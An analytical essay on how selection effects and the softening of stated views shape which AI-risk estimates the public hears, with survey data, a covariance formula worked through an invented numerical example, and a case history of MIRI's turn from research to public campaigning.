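# Selection effects that make pessimists the public face of AI safety

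## What is claimed and what has to be estimated

A small number of researchers, executives and campaigners do most of the public talking about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). Critics claim that these people are more pessimistic than the researchers they seem to represent. If so, people who follow the subject through interviews and news reports will overestimate how confidently most experts expect disaster. Other critics claim the reverse, that researchers are more frightened than they admit. Nobody can check either claim without first settling which researchers and which of their beliefs it concerns.

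AI safety is the work of preventing serious harm from advanced AI, and safety researchers do that work at companies, universities and non-profits. Most AI researchers work on other things. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), a survey of people who had published at major conferences and journals, defines AI safety research as work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI systems rather than making them more capable. Its examples include policy research and methods for understanding how a model reaches its answers, so the field can include people who rarely think about extinction. Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, employ safety researchers alongside the staff who make the models more capable.

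A risk estimate, often called p(doom) in the field, is the probability a person gives to AI causing human extinction or a similar catastrophe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, at 99%, with Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern AI, at effectively zero. Because estimates differ this much, the public's impression of what experts think depends heavily on which experts become visible speakers, meaning researchers and advocates whose views reach the general public.

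That dependence is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the cases we see were not picked at random from the group we want to know about. For example, diners are much more likely to review a restaurant after getting food poisoning or having the best evening of their year than after an ordinary meal. A person who reads only the reviews will think the restaurant is wonderful or dreadful, even if every reviewer is honest.

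*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the median audience member put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at around 50%. AI researchers had given a median of 5% to nearly the same question. The paper gives the audience's self-selection as one likely reason for the gap. It also notes that the audience was a different kind of population, the question had a few extra words, people answered in bands, and AI had advanced for more than two years between the two surveys. Selection usually occurs alongside other differences like these, so its size is hard to estimate from a simple comparison.

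### Speaking, shading and entering the field

Arguments about pessimists in public often run together three processes that need different evidence.

Speaking, as a selection effect, concerns who goes public. Suppose a lab has fifty safety researchers and two of them give interviews. The public's impression of the lab's views then depends on which two. If more pessimistic researchers are more likely to be heard, those who are heard will, on average, be more pessimistic than their colleagues, even if none of them exaggerates.

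Shading means stating a view in public as milder or starker than one holds it in private. It changes what people say but not who speaks. Persuading the silent forty-eight to give interviews would correct for selective speaking, but not for shading if all fifty had the same reasons to soften their words. Correcting for shading requires knowing what people say anonymously.

People also sort themselves much earlier, when they choose a career. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who puts the chance of AI doom at around 10%, quotes a colleague on this. Someone whose first reaction to the case for AI risk is that the odds must be below one in a million will probably do something else rather than spend years as the field's dissenter. That leaves many people improving the arguments for concern and few working full time on the best arguments against.

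*But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025) reproduces a more exact account by Philip Trammell. Newcomers hear a first round of arguments, and how convincing the arguments seem depends on their real strength plus some random error. Newcomers who find them weak leave. The rest raise their remaining objections, hear a second round, and so on. After a few rounds, nearly everyone still present believes the claim and can truthfully report that most people who have studied it in depth agree. But a random person made to hear every round might well have remained unconvinced. Raemon commented on the post that reading the critics over several years had made Raemon more concerned, because their replies seemed to miss the main points. Reading critics is a reasonable way to test the arguments, but Trammell's filter would also produce weak critics, since people who leave early have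 little reason to refine their objections.

Selection into the field affects how far outsiders should defer to safety researchers as a group. It matters much less for whether visible speakers represent that group, because the speakers and their quieter colleagues went through the same selection.

Entry into AI research may also favour optimists. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys of AI researchers may over-represent people who are optimistic about the field's potential. Such people are not necessarily optimistic about safety, since someone who expects AI to become very powerful may fear it more for that reason. Still, people who think a technology will probably end in disaster have a motive not to build it. When an engineer or forecaster becomes alarmed and moves into safety work, the group they leave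 also becomes slightly less worried on average.

### Which researchers

A safety researcher at Anthropic is an AI researcher, a safety researcher and a frontier-lab employee. Most people in any one of those groups are not in all three, and the groups hold different views. Field asked 111 AI experts whether people generally overstate the catastrophic risks of advanced AI, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. Only about 9% of the respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship in Cambridge, so their exact average is not very reliable. The industry average covers engineers and researchers at any company, so it doesn't show what frontier-lab staff think.

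Whether a speaker counts as a pessimist can depend on the comparison group. Geoffrey Hinton won a Nobel Prize for work that underlies modern AI and now often warns about the technology. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives his risk estimate as 10–20%. That looks pessimistic next to the median of 5% among AI researchers, but it is not unusual. Depending on the question's wording, between 41% and 51% of the researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed gave at least 10%. A minority with very high figures pulled the mean up to about 16%, which is within Hinton's range.

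The same list puts Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has warned of extinction for two decades, above 95%. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, is above 80%, and Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist turned safety researcher, is at 50%. Hinton is one of the more optimistic people in this group. But the list is itself a product of selection, because it includes only people who have named a number in public, so it can't represent safety researchers as a whole.

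The claim that Hinton is "more pessimistic than researchers" could be true if it compares him with the median AI researcher but false if it compares him with safety researchers. No one can test it until the critic says which group they mean.

### Which question

Risk estimates also answer different questions, even when they appear side by side. Grace and colleagues gave each respondent one of three versions of a question. The first was about the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" (median 5%). The second was about the same outcome resulting from human inability to control advanced AI (median 10%). The third set a limit of 100 years (median 5%).

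The 10% is odd, because disaster through loss of control cannot be more probable than disaster from AI by any route. Different people saw the different wordings, so no individual contradicted themselves. But naming a particular mechanism seems to have doubled the typical answer, which is a reason not to read much into small gaps between one person's number and another's.

The meaning of a risk estimate can depend heavily on its time limit and conditions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) cites two high estimates of the risk of extinction. Geoffrey Irving, who formerly worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% and gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Williams's figure looks higher and far more urgent, but it isn't an overall estimate of the risk.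 Someone who agreed with it, but thought regulation or a slowdown was as likely as not and expected either to remove the danger, would put the overall risk at 35% within three years.

The outcome being estimated can also vary. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes the safety researcher Paul Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". The headline mentions extinction, but Christiano's quoted words do not, and people could permanently lose control of AI systems and still survive. The Anthropic researcher in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026), by contrast, did mean everybody's death. A list headed "p(doom)" would include both answers even though they are about different outcomes.

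People's greatest worry is an even poorer guide to their risk estimates. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked several thousand AI researchers in 2024, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment and control (keeping AI systems in line with human values and under human direction). The 3% neither conflicts with nor supports the median risk estimate of 5%, because a researcher can think extinction has a one-in-twenty chance and still worry more about fraud or misinformation, which are already happening.

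O'Donovan and colleagues chose the open question because they object that asking for probabilities treats researchers as if they had special access to the future, hides their uncertainty and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. The objection is reasonable, given how easily wording changes the answers. But their own question measures only priorities, so a researcher whose second-greatest worry is extinction looks the same in the results as one who finds the idea silly. A claim about risk estimates needs different evidence.

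### The claim that the public hears too much pessimism

The broadest version comes from the same team, at University College London. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a debate "dominated by a few powerful voices" and drawn to extreme promises as well as extreme threats. They criticize executives who promise too much as much as they criticize pessimists. Ananya Karanam, a co-author, focuses more on the pessimists. She says that reading nearly 4,000 researchers' worries gave "a very different picture" from the headlines, which feature extinction narratives and prominent individuals throwing around "probabilities of doom".

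A narrower complaint concerns the risk estimates given on podcasts. A developer made 392 episodes searchable, from shows such as AXRP and 80,000 Hours that often cover AI safety, and highlighted the guests' estimates, which ranged from about 10% to 99%. A reader objected that people who appear on AI safety podcasts, or who use the term p(doom) at all, are self-selected for high estimates, and the developer agreed. Sceptics such as LeCun and Andrew Ng seldom go on these shows, and when they do, they tend to dispute the premise rather than give a figure, so a list of estimates omits their view, however many people share it.

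Some safety researchers also think the loudest voices misrepresent them. *Big Picture AI Safety*, based on interviews with 17 safety experts in 2023 and early 2024, found the field more divided than an outsider might think. Four interviewees thought that some voices push views that are too extreme or too strange, and Yudkowsky's confidence that things will go wrong came up as an example. The interviewer had approached people at MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, but none was available.

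At least one writer who shares Yudkowsky's belief that AI threatens humanity's existence has publicly asked him to stop making public appearances, arguing that his clothes, manner and choice of debates put audiences off. This complaint is about persuasion. A speaker who holds the most common view in the field can also put audiences off, so a bad performance is not evidence of a selection effect.

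### The claim that researchers hold back

Nate Soares, the president of MIRI and Yudkowsky's co-author, thinks the public picture is too mild. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he writes that many people who understand the danger are "too cowardly" about it, especially in Washington. He describes a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern they raised was that future AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official had much bigger worries, including a superintelligence that wipes out humanity, and said this might begin within three years.

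Soares saw the same caution in SB 1047, a California bill that would have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. After the governor vetoed the bill, one of the drafters, a friend of his, thought an even milder version might have passed. People who reason like the friend may understate their concerns for strategic reasons, even if they don't fear for their own reputations.

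These are anecdotes, and Soares picked them while promoting a book that argues for bluntness. They also concern policy people and politicians more than researchers. Soares reports that members of Congress praised the book in private but would not endorse it in public, which is direct evidence of a gap between private and public speech, though not among scientists. Most people who work in AI declined to comment on the book. Their silence could reflect agreement, disagreement or a lack of time.

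Hinton told a podcast that many people in big companies are "downplaying the risk publicly" (Kumar, 2025, *'The people who control AI are oligarchs'*). He worked at Google until 2023 and knows some of these people, but he gave an impression rather than a count. David Krueger, one of the experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety*, thought the safety field was too scared of phrases like "AI might take over", which he considered a clear way to explain the concern and a good way to get attention. When an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning in September 2026, key staff still at the company publicly endorsed the warning (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

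Both accusations can be true of the same field, since the researchers who speak publicly can be more pessimistic than their colleagues and still understate their own views. The first effect raises the estimate the public hears, and the second lowers it. Suppose safety researchers put the risk at 20% on average, but only those who privately believe 40% go public, and they say 20% to avoid sounding alarmist. The public would then hear the field's actual average. If the same speakers said 30%, the public would hear too high an estimate, and if they said 10%, too low an estimate, although in all three cases only pessimists spoke and all of them understated their views.

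## Working out how selective speaking shifts the average

If pessimistic researchers are more likely than their colleagues to speak in public, the public will overestimate researchers' average risk estimate. The error could be one percentage point or thirty, depending on how steeply a researcher's probability of becoming a visible speaker rises with their risk estimate.

The public hears a researcher's view only if the researcher is willing to speak, is free to speak (an employer or a contract may forbid it), and is covered by a journalist, editor or podcast host. Multiplying the three probabilities gives the chance of being heard. If one in ten researchers with a given view is willing to speak, half of those are free to, and the media cover one in five of those who speak, the chance is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 1%.

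Each probability must describe only the people who got past the previous step. For example, the researchers most eager to speak may already have left employers who would have stopped them. Willing researchers would then be more likely to be free to speak than researchers in general, so using the rate for all researchers would underestimate the chance of being heard.

### The formula

Let x be a researcher's risk estimate and s their chance of being heard. Then:

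average among visible speakers = E[x] + Cov(s, x) / E[s]

E[x] is the average risk estimate of all researchers, which is what the public would like to know. E[s] is the average chance of being heard, or the share of all researchers who become visible speakers. Cov(s, x) is the covariance, the average over all researchers of (chance of being heard − average chance) × (risk estimate − average estimate). It is positive if pessimists are more likely to be heard, negative if optimists are, and zero if the chance of being heard doesn't tend to rise or fall with the estimate.

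The formula follows from the definition of a weighted average. Each researcher counts towards the public's average in proportion to s, so the average is E[sx] / E[s]. The covariance of s and x is E[sx] − E[s]E[x]. Substituting Cov(s, x) + E[s]E[x] for E[sx] and dividing by E[s] gives the formula.

Statisticians use the same identity for any nonrandom sample. *Sampling techniques for big data analysis in finite population inference* (2018) states it with a 1 for each person in the sample and a 0 for everyone else, which makes it exact. With probabilities instead of ones and zeros, it gives roughly the expected average, and the actual average varies by chance.

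### An invented example

In this invented example, a field has 1,000 researchers who each hold one of four risk estimates. Those with higher estimates are more likely to be heard.

| Risk estimate | Researchers | Chance of being heard | Visible speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 400 | 1% | 4 |
| 10% | 300 | 2% | 6 |
| 25% | 200 | 5% | 10 |
| 70% | 100 | 25% | 25 |
| All | 1,000 | 4.5% | 45 |

The 1,000 researchers have a mean estimate of 15.8% and a median of 10%, while the 45 visible speakers have a mean of about 46% and a median of 70%. Only one researcher in ten believes the risk is 70%, but more than half of the speakers do. An audience would come away with too high an average even though every speaker is honest and 20 of the 45 give an estimate of 25% or less.

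The formula gives the same answer. The average of s times x is 2.068 percentage points, and the average of s times the average of x is 0.045 × 15.8, or 0.711. The covariance is the difference, 1.357. Dividing it by 0.045, the average chance of speaking, gives 30.2 points, and adding that to the true mean of 15.8% gives 46%.

The chances of being heard in the example are invented, but the spread of views is fairly realistic. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) summarizes the answers of the 1,321 AI researchers whom Grace and colleagues asked the most general version of their question. The mean is almost the same as in the example, the median is half as high, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. The standard deviation, which measures how far answers typically lie from the mean, was 23 points, compared with 20 in the example.

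Hearing from more people would not correct the average if the same process selected them. A field of 10,000 researchers with the same views and the same chances of speaking would produce 450 visible speakers, and their mean would still be 46%. Election pollsters have run into this problem. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) compares the errors in a 2024 US presidential election poll, state by state, with the errors expected from chance alone. In small states such as Vermont and Wyoming, the errors were within the normal range. In California and Texas, which had some of the largest samples, the error in Donald Trump's share was more than ten standard deviations. A larger sample reduces random error but not bias, so it can make people more confident in a wrong estimate.

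*Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) gives a version of the statistician Xiao-Li Meng's formula, which expresses the error as the product of three factors. The first is the correlation between people's views and whether they are in the sample. The second is the square root of the ratio of people left out to people included, and the third is the standard deviation of everyone's views. In the invented example, these are about 0.33, 4.6 and 19.9, which multiply to the same 30 points. Even a moderate correlation can therefore produce a large error when few people speak and views vary widely. A single researcher picked at random would typically miss the true mean by about 20 points, less than the error from averaging all 45 visible speakers.

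### When silence tilts the picture

If journalists lose interest in AI and everyone's chance of being heard halves, about 22 speakers remain instead of 45, but the mix of views and the mean of 46% stay the same. In the formula, the covariance and the average chance both halve, so their ratio doesn't change. Anything that lowers everyone's chance by the same proportion shrinks the sample without changing its average.

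The reduction has to be proportional. If everyone's chance fell by one percentage point instead, the researchers at 2% would disappear from public view, those at 70% would be barely affected, and the mean among speakers would rise to about 55%.

A smaller sample also depends more on luck. If everyone's chance of speaking fell to a tenth of its original level, the public would hear from four or five people. About 8% of the time, none of them would be from the 70% group, and the field would look calm even though another field with identical views could look terrified.

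The same reasoning applies to employers who keep their staff quiet. Suppose frontier labs employ half of the 1,000 researchers and forbid their staff to speak. If the staff hold the same mix of views as outsiders, and would have spoken at the same rates as outsiders who agree with them, the ban halves the number of speakers but leaves their mean at 46%, so it adds no further distortion.

The result changes if staff and outsiders hold different views. Suppose the labs employ 300 of the researchers whose estimate is 2%, 200 of those at 10%, and nobody with a higher estimate. Silencing these employees raises the mean estimate among speakers to 53%. The rise is modest even though the rule silences half the field, because few of these people would have been heard anyway.

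An employer's rule can also shift the public average when staff and outsiders hold the same mix of views, if it restricts some views more than others. If the labs employ half of each group and let their staff say anything except that the risk is 70%, the rule silences only 50 researchers. But 12 or 13 of them would have been visible speakers, so the mean drops to 37%. The number of people silenced is therefore a poor guide to the size or direction of the shift, which depends on which views would have reached the public without the rule.

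### How small advantages multiply

In the invented example, a researcher at 70% is 25 times as likely to be heard as one at 2%. No single cause has to be that strong, because the effects multiply. Even if both researchers are equally free to speak, the one at 70% only has to be five times as willing to speak and five times as likely to get picked up.

Weaker advantages also compound quickly. Suppose 10% of researchers in a field are pessimists, and they are twice as willing to speak as other researchers. Pessimists will then make up 18% of the speakers. If news outlets are also twice as likely to cover them, they will make up 31% of the speakers in the news. If they are also twice as likely to be free to speak, perhaps because more of them work outside the labs, the three advantages multiply to eight to one and their share rises to 47%. Someone who studied only one of these causes would find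 a two-to-one advantage and might reasonably call it minor.

The factors can also offset each other. If pessimists are twice as willing to speak and twice as likely to get coverage, but only half as likely to be free to speak, their overall advantage is two to one, and their share goes back to 18%. Pessimists might not be more willing to speak, either. A researcher who puts the risk at 70% may worry about sounding like a crank or starting a panic, while a colleague who says the risk is small but worth attention sounds sober.

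Hearing disproportionately from optimists would distort the average less than hearing disproportionately from pessimists, because most researchers' estimates are already low. If the researchers in the invented field who estimate 70% were eight times as likely to be heard as everyone else, the mean among speakers would be 38%, which is 22 points too high. If they were one-eighth as likely to be heard, the mean would be 10.6%, only about five points too low. Even if they were never heard, it would fall only to 9.8%.

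### When a few people get most of the attention

So far, each visible speaker has counted once, but a few people get most of the coverage. Petersen, Vincent and Westerling (2019), in *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility*, counted the articles that mentioned each of 386 highly cited climate scientists. The median scientist appeared in 5 articles, the mean was 57.5, and the most visible appeared in more than 1,000. The paper's *Addendum* makes clear that the counts include mentions in any context, so they are a better measure of fame than of whose opinions readers took in.

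Italian newspapers covered Covid-19 in much the same way. *When scientific experts come to be media stars* (Neresini, Giardullo and colleagues, 2023) identified 774 scientists in the coverage from 2020 and 2021, and the top 25 accounted for about half of that coverage. More than a quarter of those 25 had already been prominent in the press during the previous decade. If coverage of AI works the same way, people who became known early could stay prominent long after the reasons for their prominence have gone.

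When researchers get unequal attention, s in the formula becomes the amount of attention each one gets. The same arithmetic explains why people's friends can be richer or more popular than they are. *Generalized friendship paradox in networks with tunable degree-attribute correlation* (2014) shows that the average of a trait is higher among friends than in the population whenever people with more of that trait also have more friends, because someone with fifty friends is counted fifty times.

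Unequal attention raises the average the public hears even further if the most pessimistic speakers are also the most famous. Suppose the five best-known of the 45 speakers all say 70% and get half of the attention, while the other 40 share the rest equally. The average then rises from 46% to about 56%. But if the five best-known all said 10%, it would fall to about 30%.

Among real speakers, the most famous are not always the most pessimistic. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists published estimates of 20% for Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of modern AI, 10–25% for Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and 10–30% for Elon Musk. Someone who heard mainly from these three and Hinton would get a figure well above the median AI researcher's but close to the mean, while someone who heard mainly from Yudkowsky and Yampolskiy would conclude that experts consider disaster almost certain.

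### Adding shading

The formula assumes that speakers say what they believe. To allow for shading, let d be the estimate a researcher gives in public minus the one they hold in private, so that d is negative for people who soften their views. The formula then gains a third term:

average the public hears = E[x] + Cov(s, x) / E[s] + E[sd] / E[s]

The new term is the average shading among visible speakers, so it doesn't depend on how much researchers whom nobody hears soften their views.

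If the invented speakers at 70% said 40% in public, and those at 25% said 15%, the third term would be about −19 points. The public would hear an average of 27% instead of 46%. That is closer to the true mean of 15.8%, but only because the speakers' understatement partly offsets the overrepresentation of pessimists among them.

Biologists split evolutionary change in the same way, using an equation named after George Price. *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) explains that one term is the covariance between a trait and reproductive success, and the other measures how offspring differ from their parents. Here, researchers correspond to parents and their public statements to offspring. Gardner stresses that the equation is true by definition and makes no predictions. The same is true of the formula for visible speakers, so it cannot show whether pessimists are more likely to be heard,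 only what follows if they are.

The two terms can have opposite signs for a long time. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* (Nettle, 2020) simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations. Those with the most complex songs attracted the most learners, but learners forgot the surprising parts and replaced them with something simpler. Songs became steadily simpler even though selection favoured complexity. In another simulation, learners preferred simple songs and copied them without consistent error, and average complexity fell in almost exactly the same way.

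The average the public hears about AI is just as ambiguous. If the invented speakers stopped softening their views, it would rise from 27% to 46% even though no researcher had changed their mind.

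## Judging how far urgency makes pessimists speak

A researcher who thinks AI may soon kill everyone has a reason to warn people, but also a reason to stay quiet and keep working, because their research might help prevent it. Fear leads them to speak publicly only if they think speaking will do more good than research.

### Advocacy or research

Suppose a safety researcher has to choose between campaigning full time and continuing their research. Let p be their risk estimate. Let a be the good they expect to do by campaigning if AI is otherwise heading for catastrophe, and r the good they expect to do by research in the same circumstances. Let c be what they lose by leaving research even if the danger turns out to be imaginary, such as a salary, interesting work and the respect of colleagues. They have reason to campaign if:

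p × (a − r) > c

If c is 10 and a − r is 50, for example, the researcher should campaign once their risk estimate passes 20%. Someone at 70% expects to gain 35 units from campaigning and lose 10. Someone at 1% expects to gain only half a unit, so they have little reason to give up research to tell the public that the risk is 1%.

A high risk estimate isn't enough by itself to justify campaigning. If research looks at least as useful as campaigning, a − r is zero or negative, and even someone who is certain of disaster should keep doing research. Believing that time is short often favours campaigning, because research can take decades to pay off, but laws and treaties are slow too.

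Hinton can reach millions of people with one interview, so his fame also gives him reason to speak out at a risk estimate that would lead an unknown researcher to keep doing research instead. That may help explain why some of the most famous speakers are much less pessimistic than the full-time campaigners.

The same reasoning applies to people who study the arguments for AI risk and reject them. In an online debate about whether serious thought makes people more pessimistic, one participant objected that nobody knows how many such people there are, because they have far less incentive to promote their views. An AI researcher who spends a month on the arguments and finds them weak will probably return to their old work, since writing a rebuttal would take more time and, in their view, prevent no harm. Their silence makes AI researchers look more worried as a group than they are.

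### How MIRI came to campaign

Yudkowsky and Soares's organisation, MIRI, made this choice as a group and published its reasons at each step. Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. They wanted to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring better morals. Yudkowsky then decided that this assumption was wrong, and around 2003 the group began working on how to make such AI safe. MIRI concentrated on theoretical research from 2013 and on more engineering-heavy research from 2017 to 2020, according to a strategy update that its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, published on 4 January 2024.

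MIRI's leaders lost faith in their own research before they saw much promise in talking to the public. In December 2020, Soares wrote that the 2017 research push had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. MIRI spent the next two years looking for better plans, supporting smaller research projects and writing up its views. In late 2021, Yudkowsky described humanity's position as "incredibly grim", but MIRI still aimed its outreach mostly at technical people who might do relevant research.

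They became more hopeful about the public in 2023. That February, Yudkowsky gave a long interview to the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless. He said he had time for podcasts because he was on sabbatical, burned out after 20 years of work on the problem. He hadn't settled on campaigning, and thought he might join Anthropic or a smaller research group to try technical work again, or keep explaining why the problem was hard.

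In March 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky called in *TIME* for an indefinite worldwide ban on large AI training runs. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he considered such a ban very unlikely, but that friends kept telling him people outside the technology industry were open to it. The article was the magazine's most visited page for a week.

Bourgon's update gives two reasons for the change of strategy. MIRI had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and more hope for public communication after its moderate success with it. In terms of the formula, r had fallen and a had risen. Several events in 2023 contributed. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 impressed some of the staff more than they had expected, Hinton and Bengio spoke out, and Chuck Schumer opened a US Senate forum by asking the guests for their p(doom). Bourgon still thought policy work was "very unlikely to save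 us", but thought every other plan he knew of was even less likely to work. People can therefore choose advocacy with little confidence in it if they have even less in research.

Lisa Thiergart, one of Bourgon's colleagues, dissented in the footnotes. She thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term, and that technical arguments aimed at scientific advisers, regulators and lab leaders were needed more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. She also expected influencing the labs to achieve more than regulation over the next one to three years. A short deadline made her less keen on the campaign because she doubted that governments would act quickly enough.

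The dissent did not prevail, and MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) described broad public communication and policy change as the organisation's "new top priority". On 29 May 2024, MIRI's communications manager said it aimed to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Several people had advised her team to be more diplomatic. She answered that many other organisations already took that approach, and that many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but gave a "watered-down version" in public, which left a gap for an organisation willing to be blunt. If she was right, MIRI sounded extreme partly because people with similar views were softening theirs in public.

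### The book

The communications plan included a short book for general readers. Soares later wrote in an essay for MIRI that he had noticed the message working in private meetings with elected officials in Washington, and had then told Yudkowsky that the time was right. The resulting book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, came out in September 2025. Its thesis is that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. Yudkowsky and Soares call this the default outcome, but they think humanity can still avoid it by not building superintelligence.

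Soares took the book's early endorsements as evidence that people were ready for blunt warnings. Of the approximately seven national security professionals he approached, five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement, and one had no time. But only a low proportion of the celebrities he emailed replied, and most people who work in AI declined to comment, so his evidence is a better guide to his chances with outsiders than with researchers. Outsiders' responses may matter most to someone deciding whether to campaign.

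The book reached seventh place on the *New York Times* non-fiction list. In an appeal to donors that December, MIRI (2025) reported that millions of people had seen interviews with the book's authors. MIRI had about seven full-time communications staff, including Yudkowsky and Soares, and did little technical alignment research. For 2026 it planned to spend about $3.2 million on outreach and $2.3 million on research, a category that includes most of its policy work.

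Money is a poor explanation of why MIRI began to campaign. MIRI did not expect to profit from the book, which had cost far more to produce and promote than it brought in. The appeal raised $3.4 million with matching funds, little more than half its target. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that further support then roughly tripled its reserves, but nobody at MIRI could have counted on this in 2023. The new donations do help explain how the campaign can grow. MIRI now also runs AI StopWatch, a channel for news and analysis about AI.

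MIRI was unusually pessimistic even before it moved from research to television interviews. In a 2021 survey by MIRI's Rob Bensinger, respondents from MIRI gave a median estimate of 70% for the risk from AI systems with the wrong goals, compared with 30% for all respondents. When such a group starts giving interviews, the field's visible speakers become more pessimistic on average, even if nobody else in the field changes what they do.

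The case is limited evidence. MIRI wrote these explanations for supporters and donors, and the failure of its main research programme gave it other reasons to look for a new purpose. It is also a single organisation, chosen here because it turned to the public. Equally worried organisations that decided against campaigning would have had less reason to publish a campaign strategy.

### Why pessimists keep quiet

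Bensinger suspected the opposite bias. His survey produced higher risk estimates than people in the field had usually given in public, and in the discussion that followed he suggested several reasons why pessimists might have been less willing to give a number.

The first was the fear of sounding like a crank or a doomsday prophet. Bensinger thought the same pressure had led many scientists and institutions to understate the danger of Covid-19 in early 2020. The fear is reasonable. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, published an article arguing that experts did not see superintelligent AI as a threat. He quoted an anonymous AI researcher who called the philosopher Nick Bostrom a "professional scare monger" and compared him to Donald Trump. Etzioni later apologised to Bostrom for quoting it, but a young researcher who read the article would have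 learned that pessimists could expect insults like these.

Pessimists may also worry about what their audience will do. Bensinger mentioned panic, badly designed regulation and a race to build the technology first. He added that some people may be less afraid of causing a panic than of being blamed for one. A contributor to a 2019 discussion pointed out a related problem for researchers who expect dangerous AI soon. To explain why they expect it, they might have to name the technical approaches they think will work, which could draw more people to those approaches.

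Unusual views also take more effort to defend. Most educated people assume that things will go on roughly as they are, so a researcher who puts the risk at 5% may face a few questions, while one who puts it at 70% has to justify a whole picture of the future. Even someone who doesn't mind criticism may not want to spend time answering it.

Bensinger's last reason concerned temperament. AI optimists are often optimistic because they think the world is fairly competent, so they also expect public debate to go well and are more willing to join it. A pessimist who thinks institutions handle everything badly will expect them to handle a warning badly too.

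Pessimists may also stay silent because of what others do. If the first few people to publish estimates happen to be optimists, other optimists may feel encouraged and pessimists may hold back. The 2019 contributor suggested that a researcher who sees no colleagues sharing frightening estimates may assume they have a good reason and keep quiet too. The same contributor thought pessimists might fear losing collaborators and donors, or looking as if they were frightening people for money. Someone replied that among safety researchers it could be "cool" to say scary or unpopular things. If so, a pessimist might speak more freely at a safety conference than on the evening news.

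How much these motives matter is unclear. One participant in the 2021 discussion had twice caught himself giving unusually low odds of powerful AI arriving soon because he thought high odds would put his listeners off. But another participant replied that three earlier anonymous surveys had produced notably lower average risk estimates than Bensinger's. If fear of publicity were the main reason for low estimates, all the anonymous surveys should have produced high ones.

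Soares has suggested another reason why worried people sound mild. In the comments on his essay for MIRI, he argued that safety researchers spend so long debating whether the risk is 25% or 90% that they come across as unsure when an official asks how bad things look, and forget to mention that nearly all of them consider the race to superintelligence reckless. Another commenter said he knew nobody who spoke timidly to officials for that reason. He thought it a much bigger problem that many safety researchers work at AI companies. Soares was describing people who had already got a meeting with an official, so his point is more about people understating their worries than about people staying silent.

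### When despair sets in

The formula also explains why the deepest pessimists might give up on speaking. Someone who thinks neither research nor campaigning can help will put both a and r near zero, so a higher risk estimate adds almost nothing to the case for going public.

Yudkowsky came close to this position. On 1 April 2022, he published an essay with a partly joking title about MIRI adopting a "death with dignity" strategy. He argued that humanity would almost certainly not survive, and that people should aim to improve its odds slightly without expecting to succeed. He wrote that he was taking some time partly off and trying a little less hard. One reply, *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, took his premises as given but called the framing demotivating and depressing. Several readers agreed. Another reader said that the essay had finally convinced him to work on the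 problem, because he could no longer assume that the experts would solve it.

But despair can also remove reasons for silence. Yudkowsky wrote that he had tried for a while to avoid panicking people, and that this had worked no better than anything else he had tried. He saw no plans left for a panic to disrupt, so he thought he might as well speak plainly. In the formula, c had fallen along with his hopes, so he had less to lose by speaking. The famous interviews came within a year, during his sabbatical. He still had a little hope, and told Bankless he wouldn't keep fighting if he had none. Researchers who lose all hope may leave the field without telling anyone, and would then be missing from both the interviews and the surveys.

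### Sceptics who speak and pessimists who stay in research

Convinced sceptics also speak publicly, so fear cannot be the only motive. LeCun has argued against AI doom for years, and Etzioni made his case in a national magazine. Quintin Pope, a researcher who reportedly put the risk at about 1%, wrote detailed replies to Yudkowsky's arguments and co-wrote an essay claiming that AI is easy to control. Soares complained, in the same comments, that many people in Washington think views like LeCun's are the scientific consensus and that only a few radicals object. If he is right, some policymakers hear too much from the sceptics.

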